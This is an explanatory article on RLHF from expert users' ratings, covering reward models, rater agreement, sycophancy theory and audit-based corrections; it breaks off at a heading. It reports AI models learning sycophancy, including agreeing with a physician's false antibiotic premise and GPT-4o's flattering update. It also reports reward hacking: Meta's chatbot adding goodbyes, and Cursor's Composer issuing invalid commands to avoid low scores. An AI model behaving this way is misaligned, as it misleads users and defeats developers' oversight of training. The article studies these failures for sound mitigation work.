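# Collecting feedback from expert users so that it rewards accuracy over approval

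## How professionals' ratings train a model, and how it can learn to please them

Organizations that run AI models for doctors, programmers, analysts and other professionals to use at work often improve the models with feedback from these expert users. The easiest feedback for them to give is an approval rating, an immediate judgment of whether they liked an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a choice between two answers. An accuracy label records whether the answer was correct, based on a check that doesn't depend on the user's approval. The two usually agree because professionals tend to like correct answers. When they differ, training on approval ratings can produce a model that agrees with users who are wrong.

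Organizations have four main ways to make feedback reward accuracy. They can keep collecting approval ratings and correct them statistically. They can wait for outcomes, such as a biopsy result or a resolved forecast, and label each answer by what happened. They can send answers that raters or models disagree about to expert reviewers. Or they can use adjudication panels, in which several experts settle a case's label by vote, tie-break or discussion. Whichever method they use, the labels train the model in much the same way.

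Suppose a hospital group runs an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month from its clinicians. An urgent-care physician tells it that an otherwise healthy adult with acute bronchitis needs an antibiotic, and asks which one. The premise is wrong, because most acute bronchitis is viral and antibiotics rarely help. The assistant can agree and name a drug, or correct the physician and advise against antibiotics.

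### From the click to the retrained model

The physician reads the answer and clicks thumbs-up, thumbs-down or, most often, nothing. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, the signal they used for training. At that rate, the hospital would collect ten reactions a month. Suppose its clinicians instead rate one answer in twenty, which gives 500 ratings a month. The group stores each rating with the question, the earlier conversation and the answer.

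The clinicians' five hundred ratings cannot train the model directly, because during training it writes many thousands of new answers that no clinician has seen. The group therefore trains a reward model to rate those answers in the clinicians' place. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.

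When ratings come as choices between two answers, engineers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Raters split evenly when the rewards are equal, and choose A about 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1. The formula can also be solved for the reward gap, which is ln(P / (1 − P)) when a share P of raters prefer A. Training adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

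A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so there is no pair to compare. Han and colleagues treated the problem as classification, training a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a Love reaction. To test how much accuracy is lost without pairs, they took a public set of paired preferences, kept one answer from each pair and labeled it good or bad. The reward model they trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one they trained on the intact data, so a hospital that collects only thumbs ratings can still build a working reward model.

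The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers to a set of questions, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The procedure, from human ratings through the reward model to the retrained assistant, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The group then deploys the new version, clinicians rate its answers, and the cycle repeats.

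A model can be retrained on users' feedback within hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-completion model and gather programmers' reactions for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than before, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28% in relative terms. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that can ship a new version of Composer, the company's coding agent, every five hours.

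### Approval against accuracy

Suppose the hospital group asks a senior physician to check all 500 rated answers against guidelines and patient records, without seeing the ratings. Each answer would then have an approval rating and an accuracy label, which together place it in one of four cells.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 400 (advises against the antibiotic; the clinician takes the point) | 40 (names an antibiotic, as the clinician asked) | 440 |
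| **Rejected** | 30 (advises against the antibiotic; the clinician finds this unhelpful) | 30 (names a drug at the wrong dose; the clinician notices) | 60 |
| **Total** | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The monthly totals look reassuring. Clinicians approved 88% of the answers, and 86% were correct. But they also approved 40 of the 70 wrong answers, and the reward model will learn from those 40 as examples of good work and from the 30 correct but rejected answers as examples of bad work. (The counts are made up; how often professionals really catch wrong answers is a question for experiments.)

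Percent agreement is the simplest measure of how well two sets of labels match. Here it is the share of answers that were both approved and correct or both rejected and wrong, 430 out of 500, or 86%. The figure flatters whenever one label is much more common than the other. Two people handing out positive labels at random, to 88% and 86% of the answers, would already match on 77% of them. Cohen's kappa takes this chance agreement out:

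κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. For the table it is (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38, which looks much worse than 86%. For scores on a scale, such as one to five stars, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and noise. Kappa and the ICC are the usual measures of inter-rater reliability, or how closely raters agree on the same cases.

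Developers often report percent agreement alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 75% agreement between an automated fact-checker and human reviewers on whether claims were factual. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.22 if both had judged 80% of claims true, and 0.5 if both had judged half of them true. Agreement is also different from accuracy. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements by hand, they found that the automated checker tended to catch more real errors than the humans had.

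Unreliable labels also make progress hard to see. Three annotators at Meta judged the same pairs of chatbot answers for *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the company's social chat models. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against one annotator picked at random, and from 66.8% to 71.0% when measured only on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

### When optimization raises agreement with false beliefs

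Sycophancy, which means affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong, remains common in medicine. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models in the role of a clinician as a patient pressed a mistaken belief over three turns. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief 23.2% of the time overall, and 32.1% of the time when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. Even the two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, sometimes switched.

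Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF can make this worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition under which it does. They start from the standard training objective, which is to choose the model that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, old model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one's. The number β is the optimization strength, and a larger β lets the reward pull the model further from where it started. In the best solution, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

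Now take a question that contains a false belief, and let A equal 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues then reads

(share agreeing after training) − (share agreeing before) = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the answers the old model gives and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those answers. In words, optimization raises agreement with a false belief exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to carry the larger weights. If p is the share of old answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z. When β is small, the sign depends on plain averages: agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) matters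 in practice too. A model that almost never accepts the false premise gives optimization very little to amplify.

The bronchitis question shows how fast the effect can grow. Suppose all agreeing answers have one reward, all correcting answers have another, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The old assistant agreed with the false premise 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by e^(0.20β). At β = 5, the factor is about 2.7 and the assistant agrees 41% of the time. At β = 10, the factor is about 7.4 and it agrees 65% of the time, so a slight preference among raters has produced an assistant that usually tells the physician which antibiotic to prescribe.

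A system can favor agreement without retraining the model. In best-of-N sampling, it draws N answers from the model and shows the user the one with the highest reward. Since agreeing answers always score a little higher in this example, the user sees agreement whenever at least one of the N answers agrees. With four draws, that happens 59% of the time.

In real data, rewards vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones, and Shapira and colleagues show that the type that wins more comparisons can then have the lower average reward. The average reward gap depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat the correction with 60% of raters, while the tenth is so dangerous that only 1% prefer it. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09,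 so the correcting answers have the higher average reward. This is mildly good news for expert feedback, because professionals' near-unanimous rejection of a dangerous answer can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. Under strong optimization, however, the weights e^(βr) grow so steeply that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even where correcting answers score better on average.

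Raters may favor an agreeing answer because it feels more supportive, or because they share the false belief it repeats and so think it is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, and that independent raters would weaken it. The conjecture matters a great deal for expert users because they routinely rate answers to their own questions, as when the physician who believes in the antibiotic rates the answer about it.

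To measure how often reward models favor agreement over correction, the team took factual questions from public benchmarks and added either a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. The team then ran best-of-N sampling on a different language model. Drawing more answers raised the rate of sycophancy on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and lowered it on prompts where correcting answers did. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

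The 30–40% figure is rough. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, so the groups may differ in warmth or assertiveness as well as in agreement. The reward models are also small by commercial standards, and one prompt asks for the assistant's favorite color, where there is no false belief to correct. The best-of-N result is more reliable because the measured gap predicted the behavior of a model that had received neither set of instructions.

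### Penalizing agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose leaves the ratings alone and changes the reward. On questions that contain a false belief, training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. They looked for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the old one did. They proved that exactly one such model exists and that the penalty producing it is

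λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the bronchitis example, this works out to 0.20 at every optimization strength, the same as the reward gap. The assistant goes on agreeing 20% of the time, so the penalty keeps sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce it.

This part of their work is theory, but an earlier experiment supports the general idea. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to score how sycophantic an answer was, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They tested this on feedback about 300 poems, with the user saying they liked or disliked each one. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the corrected one.

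Unlike poems, a hospital's questions have correct answers. To apply Shapira and colleagues' penalty, the group must know which of its clinicians' beliefs are false, which requires accuracy labels of some kind. It also needs a detector that recognizes implied agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors.

### Reactions as rewards in deployed products

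Han and colleagues give the most detailed public account of what happens when a company adds user reactions to its training rewards. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Live users then each chatted with one version, and each version received at least a million prompts. At the lower Love weight of 0.1, Love reactions rose by 9.7%, while the average score from a separate helpfulness reward model, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgments, fell by 4%. At the higher weight of 0.3, Love reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

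The model's answers became more cheerful and included more goodbyes. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% at the higher weight, and some conversations ended before the user had finished. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its reward through a feature that happens to accompany good ratings. The Love reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, which is more worrying for a hospital. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

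*CharacterFlywheel* reports a similar problem with thumbs-up data. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the final, concrete answer, so a model of thumbs-up behavior scored verbose answers above useful questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Even for a chatbot meant to be engaging, these signals were too crude to use as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, so the project kept them as extra scores for ranking candidate training examples.

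Programmers are closer to the hospital's clinicians, since they have a task to finish and can see whether the code runs. Jackson and colleagues report modest gains from training the coding model Composer on programmers' behavior. Its edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The team also caught two cases of reward hacking. The training pipeline discarded examples containing invalid tool commands, so Composer began issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a low score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The engineers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

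Jackson and colleagues argue that real users with work to do are hard to fool, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. The argument is sound if that condition holds. A programmer finds out within the hour that an edit was bad, but the physician with the bronchitis patient may never find out that a recommendation was, because most such patients recover with or without the antibiotic.

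### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure of this kind. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because such feedback can favor more agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed, so the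 episode is weaker evidence against thumbs-up data than many retellings suggest.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Several of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

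The A/B tests could hardly have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because they measured users' approval. One of the rewards OpenAI had just added also measured approval, so a model that had learned to please its users would do well on both the tests and the reward. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but OpenAI said they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, which left the testers' unease as the only warning.

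By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval. In its fuller account, OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a launch on qualitative concerns even when the A/B tests looked good.

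For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, a practical method similar to the agreement penalty. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. We would expect a model trained to lower this score to do so, and none of these figures measures whether the less sycophantic answers were correct.

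## The case for asking users and correcting their ratings

The GPT-4o episode is an argument against rewarding raw approval, but an organization can still ask its users better questions and correct their answers for known biases. This is usually the cheapest way to collect feedback, and it draws on knowledge that an outside checker rarely has.

A clinician who asks for a summary of a record knows what decision she has to make, what she has already read and what the patient said that morning. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot of an assistant with 28 physicians at a Brussels university hospital. One physician commented that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology, and the team found that the hospital's data interface had not indexed the pathology results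 correctly. Another gave a thumbs-up because the assistant had suggested tuberculosis, which the doctors had not considered and now planned to rule out. If tuberculosis was ruled out, a label based on the outcome would count the suggestion as a mistake, even though the physician was glad to have it.

Ratings also arrive within minutes and concern the questions people are asking now. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) examines 107 comments about an agent that drafts notes inside a health-record system. Clinicians complained that it attributed statements to the wrong speaker, so the engineers rewrote its instructions to distinguish between patients, clinicians and relatives, and those complaints almost stopped. Error reports fell from 78.6% of feedback in September to 30.0% in December. This share is not an error rate, and it would also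 have fallen if satisfied users had started commenting more.

### Acceptance as the target

Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, go further and argue that acceptance is a better target than correctness for a tool used at work. Medical benchmarks mostly measure correctness, but clinicians abandon even accurate tools if they find them irrelevant or can't act on the output, so a correct answer still fails if it doesn't fit the task. The Stanford team concedes that a thumbs-down is a noisy sign of low usefulness and may reflect style as well as substance.

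Their evidence comes from an assistant built into the electronic health records of an academic medical center. Between September 2025 and April 2026 it logged 74,729 interactions, and users gave 1,196 of them (1.6%) a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team removed follow-up questions, incomplete records and test queries, which left 878 rated interactions, a third of which users had rejected.

The team then trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to predict whether the user would reject an answer before the assistant gave it. They tested it on 19 weeks of later ratings, retraining it each week. Its AUROC was 0.719, which means it would give a randomly chosen rejected interaction a higher risk than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital could use such predictions to decide which questions need extra checks. At one setting, the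 classifier caught 158 of the 168 rejections in the test period, but it also flagged 188 of the 259 answers that users accepted.

Most of the predictor's performance came from context. Its AUROC was 0.618 when it used only the text of the question, compared with 0.715 when it used only the user's role, the department and the language model that answered. Users rejected 47% of the answers from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from the newer GPT-4.1 mini, so the ratings seem to reflect a difference in quality between the models, unless the two received different kinds of question.

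The differences between roles are harder to interpret. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing clinical detail. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians need more specific answers, while nurse practitioners may need only a high-level summary. The physicians may also have caught errors that the nurse practitioners missed. A hospital that wants to reward accuracy needs to distinguish between these explanations, but it can't do so from these data, which include no independent check of the answers.

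### Complaints about focus and scope

Users often give low ratings for reasons other than error. Trip Database, a medical search service, reviewed hundreds of ratings of AskTrip, its tool for answering clinicians' questions, and found that about 15% were low. One of the most common complaints was that an answer drifted from the question, for instance by discussing a topic generally when the user had asked about a particular drug comparison or patient group. Such an answer would still be labeled accurate. Other users objected to polished answers that rested on thin evidence, which is relevant to accuracy. About a third wanted longer answers, so the company plans to show a short summary with detail that users can expand.

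*ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about patient populations in general practices. Its users could reply to the prompt "Was this useful?", and in four months they gave 14 thumbs-downs. Several came from practice managers who had asked how to add or edit a user account, which the agent could not do. The developers rightly added the feature, but an automatic training pipeline could instead have penalized the model for honestly saying it couldn't help.

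### Asking about correctness separately

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating combines all these complaints. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what an overall score leaves out. They had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten types of error in the same outputs. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

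The hospital can ask users separate questions about correctness, usefulness and tone. It can then use the correctness answers as evidence of accuracy, use the usefulness answers to improve focus and length, and give the tone answers little weight in training. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found a similar benefit with an AI rater. GPT-4 judged factual accuracy better when a prompt asked about accuracy alone than when it also asked about helpfulness and language.

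Asking separate questions doesn't produce fully independent judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers a model had written for a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression had affected the other scores. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, worked examples and trained raters to reduce the problem. These measures wouldn't help with the physician who believes that bronchitis needs an antibiotic, because he would sincerely mark the correction as wrong.

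Asking physicians to name the specific error gives the hospital something it can check. The Brussels assistant offered a menu of reasons after each rating, including omission, misunderstanding, factual error and hallucination. The physicians gave reasons for 16 of their 22 thumbs-downs. Six were omissions, two were factual errors and one was a hallucination, a statement that the record didn't support. The assistant had written that doctors were considering palliative care. The physician commented that this was true but that no note mentioned it.

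One of the thumbs-ups, by contrast, came with a comment that the assistant had named the wrong muscle in describing an eye operation. The click alone would have entered the training data as praise, but the comment lets a reviewer check the answer against the surgeon's letter in a minute or two and record an accuracy label.

However, every extra question reduces the number of replies. The Brussels physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), which Griot and colleagues attribute to time pressure, the extra clicks and the lack of a reason to endorse an answer that was merely good enough. The volume of feedback fell further once using the assistant became routine. A sensible form would therefore start with one click and ask users to identify any error only after a thumbs-down or a small random sample of thumbs-ups.

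### Who answers, and how to weight them

The people who rate an assistant may differ from the people who use it. In the Stanford data, residents, who are doctors in specialist training, used the assistant frequently but seldom rated it. Registered nurses rated it much more often, as did staff in primary care and inpatient units. A model trained on these ratings would learn little about what residents want from a summary compared with what nurses want. The direction of the bias is unknown. Residents rejected 38% of the answers they rated and registered nurses 32%, but the residents' figure is based on only 21 ratings. Unell and colleagues left the effects of this selection to future work.

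A few enthusiasts can also dominate the feedback. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on software that drafts clinical notes from recorded visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Across 50,123 visits, 55 of the 470 physicians left all 467 comments, and one physician wrote 151 of them. The 67 comments about sleep medicine seem to reflect a single specialist rather than a major trouble spot. The comments were still valuable, since 72 of them reported errors in medication names, doses or instructions. Dai and colleagues warn against reading silence as satisfaction, because a physician may fix the note without commenting.

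One remedy is to prompt users for ratings at random. The hospital's software would pick, say, 1,000 of the month's 10,000 answers and ask for a rating of each, so that strong feelings no longer determine which answers users are asked to rate. Users can still ignore the prompt, so the next step is to weight the replies. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok does both. The app inserts short surveys into the video feed and asks users who call a video unsuitable to say why. A second model estimates each user's chance of answering a survey, and training weights each reply by one divided by that chance. A reply from someone who answers one survey in ten therefore counts five times as much as one from someone who answers half of them. After TikTok launched its survey-based ranking, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

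The same arithmetic works for the hospital group. Suppose its 500 monthly ratings, with their 88% approval, came from these users:

| Role | Answers received | Ratings given | Approval | Weight per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2,000 | 300 | 95% | 6.7 |
| Senior physicians | 4,000 | 160 | 80% | 25 |
| Residents | 4,000 | 40 | 67.5% | 100 |

Each weight is the number of answers divided by the number of ratings. Weighted approval is 0.2 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 67.5, or 78%, ten points below the raw figure. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 40 residents' ratings now make up two-fifths of it. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error from chance in sampling, rises from about 1.5 points to 3.2.

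Users in the same role often rate good and bad answers at different rates, and weighting by role doesn't correct for this. Trip Database regards its 15% as an overestimate because dissatisfied people are more likely to write in. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* why ratings alone aren't enough to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about dosing and leave 20 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, 500 answers were satisfactory. If 10% of dissatisfied users respond but only 2.5% of satisfied users do, the same counts mean that 800 were satisfactory.

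Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, tested several corrections on simulated ratings, using GPT-4's scores in place of users' true satisfaction. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and statistical models that had to infer response rates from the ratings were off by 22 to 33. A model that started from rough outside estimates of how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outweigh them was off by only 4 to 13. They say any operator can get both figures from its own feedback channel. This seems optimistic, since in the dosing example the channel shows twenty thumbs-ups and twenty thumbs-downs in both cases. A hospital would do better to ask a small random sample of users for ratings and follow up with those who don't reply.

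Where it can't do that, it can work out how much the result depends on the users who didn't respond. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* reports a pilot of a clinical assistant in which 16 of 29 participants completed the final evaluation. Their net promoter score, which is the percentage who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not, was 81.2. The paper's conservative figure of 44.8 counts the 13 missing participants as neutral. If they count as critics, the score is zero.

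### Correcting approval with an audit sample

Even perfect weighting would recover only what all users think of the answers, and users may be wrong about which answers are correct. To correct for this, the hospital needs an audit sample, a random sample of answers that experts check carefully for accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines a small audit with a large number of easily obtained predictions.

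Since only one answer in twenty has a rating, the hospital first trains a model on past ratings to predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for every answer. It then draws 400 of the month's 10,000 answers at random, and a senior physician labels each one correct or wrong without seeing the prediction. The estimate is

accuracy = (predicted approval over all answers) − (predicted approval in the audit − accuracy in the audit)

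Suppose the model predicts an average approval of 90% over the 10,000 answers. For the audited answers, it predicts 91%, and the physician finds 88% correct. Predicted approval therefore overstates accuracy by 3 points, so the estimated accuracy for the month is 90 − 3, or 87%. This is one point below the audit's own figure because the audited answers had slightly higher predicted approval than the month's answers as a whole, which suggests they were slightly easier.

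The gain from the predictions is precision. The standard error of the estimate is

√(variance of (prediction − correctness) / 400 + variance of prediction / 10,000)

Approval and correctness each count as 1, and their opposites as 0. If 5% of audited answers are approved but wrong and 2% are rejected but correct, the prediction (approval) minus correctness is +1 for the 5%, −1 for the 2% and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.07 − 0.03², or about 0.069, and the standard error is about 1.35 points. With the audit alone, the variance is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106, and the standard error is about 1.6 points. Without the predictions, the physician would have to check about 580 answers to bring the standard error down to 1.35 points.

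Angelopoulos and colleagues report similar or larger savings in the sciences. To test whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels from human volunteers with the help of an image classifier and 449 without it. The saving was smaller in an analysis of health insurance, where the predictions were less informative and the number of labels needed fell from 6,653 to 5,569.

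With a weaker signal, the method gives the hospital a less precise estimate than the audit alone. Suppose 8% of audited answers are approved but wrong and 4% are rejected but correct, so that predicted approval is 93% and accuracy is 89%. The variance of the difference is 0.12 − 0.04², or about 0.118, which is larger than the 0.098 for correctness. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, against 1.6 from the audit alone.

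The formula gives a rough rule that the plain correction helps when prediction and physician disagree on a smaller share of answers than p(1 − p), where p is the assistant's accuracy. This limit is about 10.6% at 88% accuracy and about 2.9% at 97%, so ratings have to become more reliable as the assistant improves. In the earlier table of 500 rated answers, approval and correctness differed on 14%, above the limit of 12%, so those ratings would have made the estimate worse.

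A tuned version known as PPI++ reduces this risk by discounting a weak signal. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies this form to the evaluation of AI output:

accuracy = (accuracy in the audit) + λ × (predicted approval over all answers − predicted approval in the audit)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 gives the audit alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and the best value depends on how strongly predictions correlate with correctness. In the first example, the best λ is about 0.70 and the standard error falls to 1.27 points. In the second, the best λ is about 0.33 and the standard error is 1.50 points, slightly below the 1.56 from the audit alone.

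However, the hospital has to estimate λ from the same small audit, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that errors in the estimate can outweigh the benefit. For data that follow a bell curve, the tuned method beats the audit alone only if the correlation between predictions and true labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the size of the audit. This threshold is 0.05 for 400 answers and 0.24 for 20, so the second example's correlation of 0.28 is well above the first but only slightly above the second. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same answers to choose λ and calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too narrow. Splitting the audit in half and using each half to choose λ for the other avoids this. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels a given test requires. In the first example,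 a standard error of one point takes about 760 audited answers with the plain correction and 1,056 without it.

An accurate average helps the hospital decide whether to release a version, but training requires a signal for each answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to training. The training program calculates the reward model's error against the predicted labels on all 10,000 answers, then corrects it by adding the average change in error on the audited answers when the physician's labels replace the predicted ones. In expectation, the sum equals the error that the hospital would have measured with a physician's label on every answer. However, the audit in the first example contains only 20 answers that were approved but wrong, too few for a reward model to learn much about which answers mislead clinicians. If most of them involve a false premise in the question, the hospital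 could collect more examples of that kind and apply the agreement penalty in those cases.

### Why the correction expires

The three-point correction was measured on one model's answers and may not fit another's. Suppose the hospital trains the next version to raise predicted approval, and approval climbs from 90% to 95%. Using last month's correction, the hospital would report 92% accuracy, a gain of five points. But approval can rise because the model has learned to repeat clinicians' mistakes. If the share of answers that are approved but wrong has grown from 5% to 12%, while 2% are still rejected but correct, true accuracy has fallen from 87% to 85%.

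Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the audited answers and the rest come from the same source. Retraining breaks that assumption, and optimization shifts the new answers toward those the approval model overrates.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how well a correction transfers. They collected answers to 4,961 prompts from five versions of an AI system, which differed in the model or its instructions. A cheap AI judge scored the answers, and GPT-5, which is more expensive, provided the reference scores. They fitted the correction on the base version and checked it on the other four. It held for a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a reworked prompt, but for a deliberately unhelpful version the corrected scores averaged 0.31 above the reference scores. Because GPT-5 is itself a model, the experiment can show whether a correction transfers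 between versions, but not whether it recovers the truth.

The hospital could reuse its old audit by giving more weight to answers that the new version would be likely to write, but this may work poorly. When Landesberg and Narayan tried it, they ranked only 47% of pairs of versions correctly, about as well as chance. The base version had rarely written the kinds of answers that the other versions favored, and reweighting can't make up for answers that aren't in the sample. When they instead used the corrected judge to score fresh answers from each version, they ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

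They recommend checking a small, fresh sample of each new version's answers against the reference. If the average gap between corrected and reference scores is no longer zero, the developer should fit a new correction or decline to state a level of quality. These checks limit how often the hospital can safely retrain. At five minutes an answer, a physician needs about 33 hours to audit 400 answers, while Cursor can ship a new version of its coding agent every five hours. Auditing 100 answers would take about eight hours, but even in the first example the standard error would be about 2.6 points, too large to detect a two-point fall in accuracy reliably.

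## The case for waiting for outcomes

Auditing answers is slow, and each label is still one physician's judgment. For some answers, the hospital can instead wait for an outcome label, which records what later happened, such as whether a biopsy found cancer or whether the patient came back within two weeks. A physician who favors an antibiotic may rate an answer higher because it agrees with him, but the answer's wording doesn't affect the biopsy result.

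Outcome labels can also discourage a model from agreeing with a clinician's false belief. Events will tend to contradict answers that repeat the belief, so those answers earn a lower average reward. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues implies that mild optimization then reduces agreement with the belief. Unlike the agreement penalty, outcome labels don't require anyone to work out beforehand which beliefs are false. However, outcomes come late, are missing for many patients and depend partly on chance.

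### Scoring a probability

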